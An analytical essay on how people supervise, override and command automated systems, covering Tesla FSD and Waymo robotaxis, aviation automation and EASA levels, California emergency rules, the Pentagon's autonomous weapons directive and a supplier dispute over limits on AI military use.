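NHTSA is investigating whether drivers get a fair chance to supervise. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents of cars committing traffic violations, such as running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. The incidents include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In some, the car had stopped correctly at a red light and then drove on. If such a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared towards crossing traffic 10 metres away, a driver who reacts in 2.14 seconds, the average in the level 2 experiments, can stop it after about 6 metres. A driver who is holding a phone and needs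 1.33 seconds longer is already in the path of the traffic when they react.

In its separate investigation into poor visibility, NHTSA told Tesla in July 2026 that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, the agency can consider forcing a recall if it finds a defect and Tesla does not recall the cars.

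Operating limits can make supervision easier. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that FSD in Europe will exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50%, a change Tesla requested. Where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the car will travel at most 46 metres, instead of 63, if the driver takes three seconds to respond.

### Removing the person or acting first

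A restricted driverless service such as Waymo's avoids the takeover problem, because no passenger has to supervise. Waymo instead has to show that its cars can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, and that this condition is safe enough. Cars that stopped in the road during San Francisco's power cut had a fallback, but it obstructed the traffic behind them. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the obvious solution wherever it is simple and cheap. Shutdown often meets those conditions for a slow taxi on a city street, but not for an aircraft in flight.

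Run-time assurance keeps the person involved, but its monitor can act without waiting for them. Automatic ground collision avoidance, for example, protects unconscious pilots. The designer has to decide whether to let the person cancel the monitor's action, and the right choice depends on how good the monitor is.

Suppose all errors are equally harmful and a monitor intervenes 100 times, 90 of them correctly. A pilot who can cancel its actions stops eight of the ten wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones, which is four or five. The power to cancel therefore improves safety. If the monitor were right 99 times out of 100, the same pilot would stop about one wrong action and five right ones, and the power to cancel would do more harm than good. A maker who wants to deny people that power therefore has to measure both the monitor's error rate and the pilots'. The designers of the original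 MCAS let it act on the aircraft repeatedly based on data from a single sensor.

### EASA's levels and the pilots' objection

EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide authority between person and machine. Soudain's *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* describes a progression from assistance through human-AI teaming to advanced automation. These levels are different from the SAE levels for cars. The table gives a possible example of each EASA level.

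| EASA level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI assists the person | Marks the runway in a camera image |
| 1B | AI helps the person decide | Recommends a cruising altitude |
| 2A | AI cooperates, doing set tasks towards the person's goal | Flies an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | AI and person collaborate and adjust who does what | Plans a diversion with the pilot |
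| 3A | AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | Flies the aircraft under supervision |
| 3B | AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands after the only pilot passes out |

At level 1 the pilot makes every decision and so stays in practice. Bainbridge's problems are worst at level 3A, where a person who rarely acts must recognise when to override the machine. At level 3B the person no longer has that task, so all the safety evidence must come from the machine. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school says EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects level 3B in 2050. Soudain's 2024 slides leave fully autonomous AI as an open question.

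The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the sole decision-makers. It considers "black box" systems, whose inputs and reasoning nobody can follow, unsuitable for safety-critical uses. The association warns that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) may stop giving answers or invent them without alerting the crew.

That warning is well founded, since a pilot cannot prepare to take over from a system that gives no sign of trouble. But engineers could read every line of MCAS's code, and the Lion Air crew still could not understand what it was doing. Pilots need to know what a system can do, when it is acting and how to stop it, which they can learn even if nobody can explain each of a network's weights. A complete explanation of a network's decision is little use to a pilot with four seconds to respond. The demand that people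 always decide also goes too far if it rules out a system that saves an unconscious pilot.

### When intervention makes things worse

People sometimes turn a manageable fault into an accident. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

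In 2002 two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems directed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the crew directed to climb to descend instead, and they did. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic system when it conflicts with a controller.

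These accidents justify giving a well-tested guard priority in the narrow situation it covers. They do not show that people usually make things worse, because a successful intervention rarely leads to an investigation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability, and that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to situations nobody planned for.

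Evidence from the 737 MAX supports both views. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them. They cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, flew on by hand and landed safely.

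## Who can stop, limit or overrule the system

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over, so people have to control it from outside. A remote employee may tell it to cross a junction, a fire officer may want it to leave a street, and a state official may close a class of roads to it. Military commanders have a similar problem with a weapon that has flown out of sight. People outside such a machine can hold four different powers over it.

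| Power | Example with a robotaxi | Example with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the permitted scope | A regulator approves roads, speeds and hours | A commander sets the area, time and kind of target |
| Approving an action | A remote employee confirms that the car may cross a junction | An operator approves a strike |
| Stopping an operation | A remote employee immobilises the car | An operator calls off an attack |
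| Withdrawing permission | A regulator suspends the permit | A defence ministry takes the weapon out of service |

A regulator can take months to decide which roads a car may use. A remote operator can approve an action in seconds, but each approval requires a working link and an operator who is free to answer. A stop command needs the link only once, but the machine must then come to rest somewhere safe. Withdrawing a permit ends the company's legal permission to operate, but its cars can stay on the street until the company removes them.

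### What remote staff can do

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate in real time. Waymo told Congress that it has never used remote driving on the road. Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

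Delay matters most for remote driving, and much less when an assistant is answering a question from a stationary car. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds each way to its American staff and 250 to its overseas staff, who make up half the workforce. If a remote driver had the longer delay and took one second to react, a car at 10 mph would travel 6.7 metres between the appearance of a hazard and the start of braking. At 2 mph it would travel 1.3 metres.

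Wrong advice is a greater danger for remote assistance. The companies told Markey's office that their cars would reject unsafe suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject advice that would send it into an object its sensors detect, but it is less likely to detect a wrong answer about whether a bus is still loading children, because it requests help when its own software cannot decide.

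According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is enough, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. California requires companies to explain how they decide the number of assistants on duty and to report their average and maximum delays, but it sets no minimum ratio or limit on delay.

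Any ratio of assistants to cars based on ordinary demand may fail when many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help twice an hour, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. These requests would keep 50 of the 70 assistants busy. If 829 of the cars then each start asking six more times an hour, the work would need 91 assistants. After ten minutes, about 430 cars would be waiting, and a new request would wait three minutes for an assistant. The real queue would be somewhat shorter, because a waiting car makes no further requests.

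### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut tested Waymo's cars on 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before crossing.

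Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

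The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest ended when somebody retrieved the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The city's emergency services struggled to get stopped cars moved quickly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm telling companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire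 crew. A dispatcher who had called to have it removed was still on hold at 5:53.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because cars already there still had to leave. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff who treat each car separately may not be able to clear them. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. This fits Waymo's own timeline, in which nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

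Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo blames the delays on the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections. A longer network failure would be a harder test, because extra assistants could not help cars that had lost their connection.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there request help less often. This shortens the queue by moving decisions from people to the software, so Waymo needs stronger evidence that the software can cross dark junctions safely. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 dark signals crossed that Saturday. Even if the cars had made every crossing without help or a collision, the 3/n rule would exclude only collision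 rates above about one in 2,300 crossings.

### California's rules for emergencies

California's new rules address the long hotline waits and the blocked streets. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies that run driverless light vehicles to certify, from 1 July 2026, that they meet several conditions.

| Requirement | What the company needs | What happens if the network fails |
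|---|---|---|
| Answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds | Staff who can see the car's situation | Officials may be unable to call |
| Answer a voice request made at the car within 30 seconds | A two-way device in the car and free staff | The device cannot reach the staff |
| Immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs | Remote staff with these powers | Staff cannot send the command |
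| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid a marked zone within two minutes | A way to turn an address or coordinates into a map limit and send it to every car | Cars without a link never receive the limit |

A few dedicated staff could meet the hotline requirement. They could have promptly answered the 31 calls in December, which occupied an average of about half a phone line over the five hours, even counting time on hold. But answering a call helps only if the person who picks up can get the car moving, and that was harder when hundreds of cars needed help.

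The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, not to the time they take to leave. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department chose this wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond state law. Under the new rule, if a zone message were sent at 5:32 pm, the company would have until 5:34 to instruct its cars. A car 500 metres inside the zone, moving at 5 metres per second, would be out just before 5:36, when the first fire crew reached the Grant Avenue fire. But a car waiting at a dark signal for a remote assistant could receive the same instruction and not move. The rule would be stronger if it also required companies to report how long their cars took to leave.

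Companies must have a redundant communications network and describe what their cars do if they lose connection. Several told Markey's office that their cars would enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. That is sensible for one car, but a thousand cars doing it at once could fill the roadside space that fire engines need. An override that police or firefighters could operate at the car, without the company's help, would still work during a network failure. California regulates such overrides but does not require them. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech think federal law may preempt some of the design requirements, including the two-way voice device.

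The same rules let the DMV use permits to control where a company's cars drive and how fast. A company needs an amended permit before it can add a new area or type of road. For an ordinary light vehicle, it must support that amendment with at least 25,000 test miles. It also needs an amended permit to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. So it could apparently raise the top speed from 45 to 60 mph on an approved type of road without an amendment, although a car crashing at 60 mph has 78% more kinetic energy than one crashing at 45.

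The DMV can immediately restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. This power could make companies slower to admit defects, so the DMV would be wise to use it sparingly against those that report faults early and restrict their own cars.

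### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to FAS, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on.

The 2023 version of the DOD directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement by deciding to launch a weapon with known behaviour into a known area, so a person need not approve each strike. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

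Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks.

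The directive therefore combines verification with restriction. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". How strict it is depends on what senior officials accept as "appropriate" judgement and "realistic" testing.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. Removing duplicate paperwork would do little harm, but shortening the tests against an adapting enemy would be much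 riskier, because a weapon's failures in combat are likely to come from conditions the enemy has chosen.

### Approving each strike or setting limits beforehand

Supporters of requiring human approval for each strike argue that only a person deciding at the moment of attack can notice what has changed, such as that a soldier is surrendering or a lorry is full of refugees. Separate approval also makes an error less likely to be repeated. If a weapon mistakes a type of ambulance for a military vehicle, an operator who notices after the first strike can refuse the second, while an unsupervised weapon may attack every such ambulance in the area. Separate approval also gives investigators an identifiable person to question about each decision.

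Supporters of preset limits reply that human approval often becomes a formality. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and its operators accepted the classification and fired. Operators add little protection when they see only the system's output and have seconds to respond.

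Approval may also take too long. Suppose 20 drones fly at a ship at 50 metres per second and its radar detects them 5 kilometres away, which gives the crew 100 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only ten drones, and the other ten reach the ship. Approval also needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A commander who sets the area, duration and type of target has time to study the ground first, and the weapon can stay within those limits without a link.

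Restricting a weapon to a set area can protect civilians better or worse than having an operator approve each strike, depending on how well the commander can predict who will be in the area. Suppose the weapon wrongly attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles it meets, and an operator who approves each strike catches 80% of these errors. With operator approval, the weapon would still attack 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets.

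| Situation | Expected wrongful attacks with limits alone | With approval of each strike as well |
|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, 2 civilian vehicles | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A convoy of 100 civilian vehicles enters the desert area | 5.1 | 1.02 |
| Town, 400 civilian vehicles | 20 | 4 |

Keeping the weapon out of the town prevents far more wrongful attacks than adding an operator there. But once the convoy has entered the desert, a limit set that morning no longer protects anyone, and the operator prevents about four wrongful attacks. A short time limit would make it less likely that a convoy arrives during the mission. If convoys arrive once every 20 hours on average, the chance of one arriving is nearly 10% during a two-hour mission but less than 1% during a ten-minute one.

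This favours tight limits in every case, and separate approval when civilians may arrive and the operator has enough time and independent information to disagree with the machine. The argument for letting the system act without approval is strongest for defence against missiles and drones over open sea, where seconds matter and few civilians are present. It is weak for attacks in towns, where commanders usually have more time and know less about who is there.

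On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate may be easier to agree on than a general requirement for human control, because American policy already contains them. They would still be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software enforces a time limit.

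### Whether a supplier may limit use

The company that makes an AI system may also want some control over its use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had safeguards in its Pentagon contract against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed the safeguards. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, among other actions against it that *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Today, 2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

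In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

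The government's best argument is about who answers for the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither soldiers nor voters choose a company's directors. Commanders also can't plan an operation around a model that its supplier might change or withdraw partway through. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer might need to check several contracts before giving an order.

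The best argument for the supplier is that the maker usually knows most about where its system fails. A ban on use in autonomous weapons can work like an operational design domain (ODD), showing the customer what the evidence does not cover. "Any lawful use" is a legal standard, and a system can be too unreliable for a lawful use. A company may also have moral objections, and a government that disagrees can usually buy from someone else. Punishing the company goes further than declining to buy from it, and could discourage other suppliers from reporting their products' limits.

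Both arguments are stronger for some of the four powers than for others. A supplier has a good claim to state the limits of its evidence and to refuse a sale on terms it does not accept. It has a much weaker claim to stop an operation already under way, because it cannot see the battlefield and is not accountable for the result. A contract could separate these powers by fixing the permitted uses before delivery and giving the government sole control over later changes to the model. This would address the worry about interference, but it would not settle the dispute if the government insists on having no limits. The supplier also could not correct a dangerous fault quickly, so the government would need its own staff to find faults and withdraw the model.

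### Command under verification, restriction and guarding

People outside a system have the fewest decisions to make when it is verified across its whole operating envelope. They mainly decide whether to put it into service and when to take it out. They still need a way to stop the system, because its specification may omit something, as operational design domains often do. But they will seldom stop it, so they will be out of practice and may not notice if the stopping method no longer works. A company can deal with this by rehearsing. San Francisco wants regulators to require such exercises with its emergency services, and to demand more of companies with larger fleets.

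Restricting where a system operates requires more continuous command than verifying it does. Somebody has to know when a street has flooded or a convoy has entered the area, change the limits, and get the change to every machine. Operators can prepare for a lost link by making permission expire. A weapon, for example, could lose its authority to attack after ten minutes unless its commander renews it. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon can no longer attack civilians once its permission expires, but it also stops protecting the soldiers who rely on it. A robotaxi whose permission expires in the middle of a junction could finish crossing, drive to a parking place it had already chosen, and wait there, so that it doesn't block traffic.

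A verified monitor may block an order from someone outside the machine. Suppose a firefighter wants a robotaxi to drive over a hose to clear the way for an ambulance, but the monitor treats the hose as an obstacle. If the firefighter cannot override the monitor, the ambulance waits, but if the firefighter can switch it off, the car might hit someone the firefighter has not seen. The monitor could instead let the firefighter override the block for the hose at 2 mph, while still stopping the car for a person. At that speed, with the half-second delay and dry-road braking used earlier, the car stops within about 53 centimetres.
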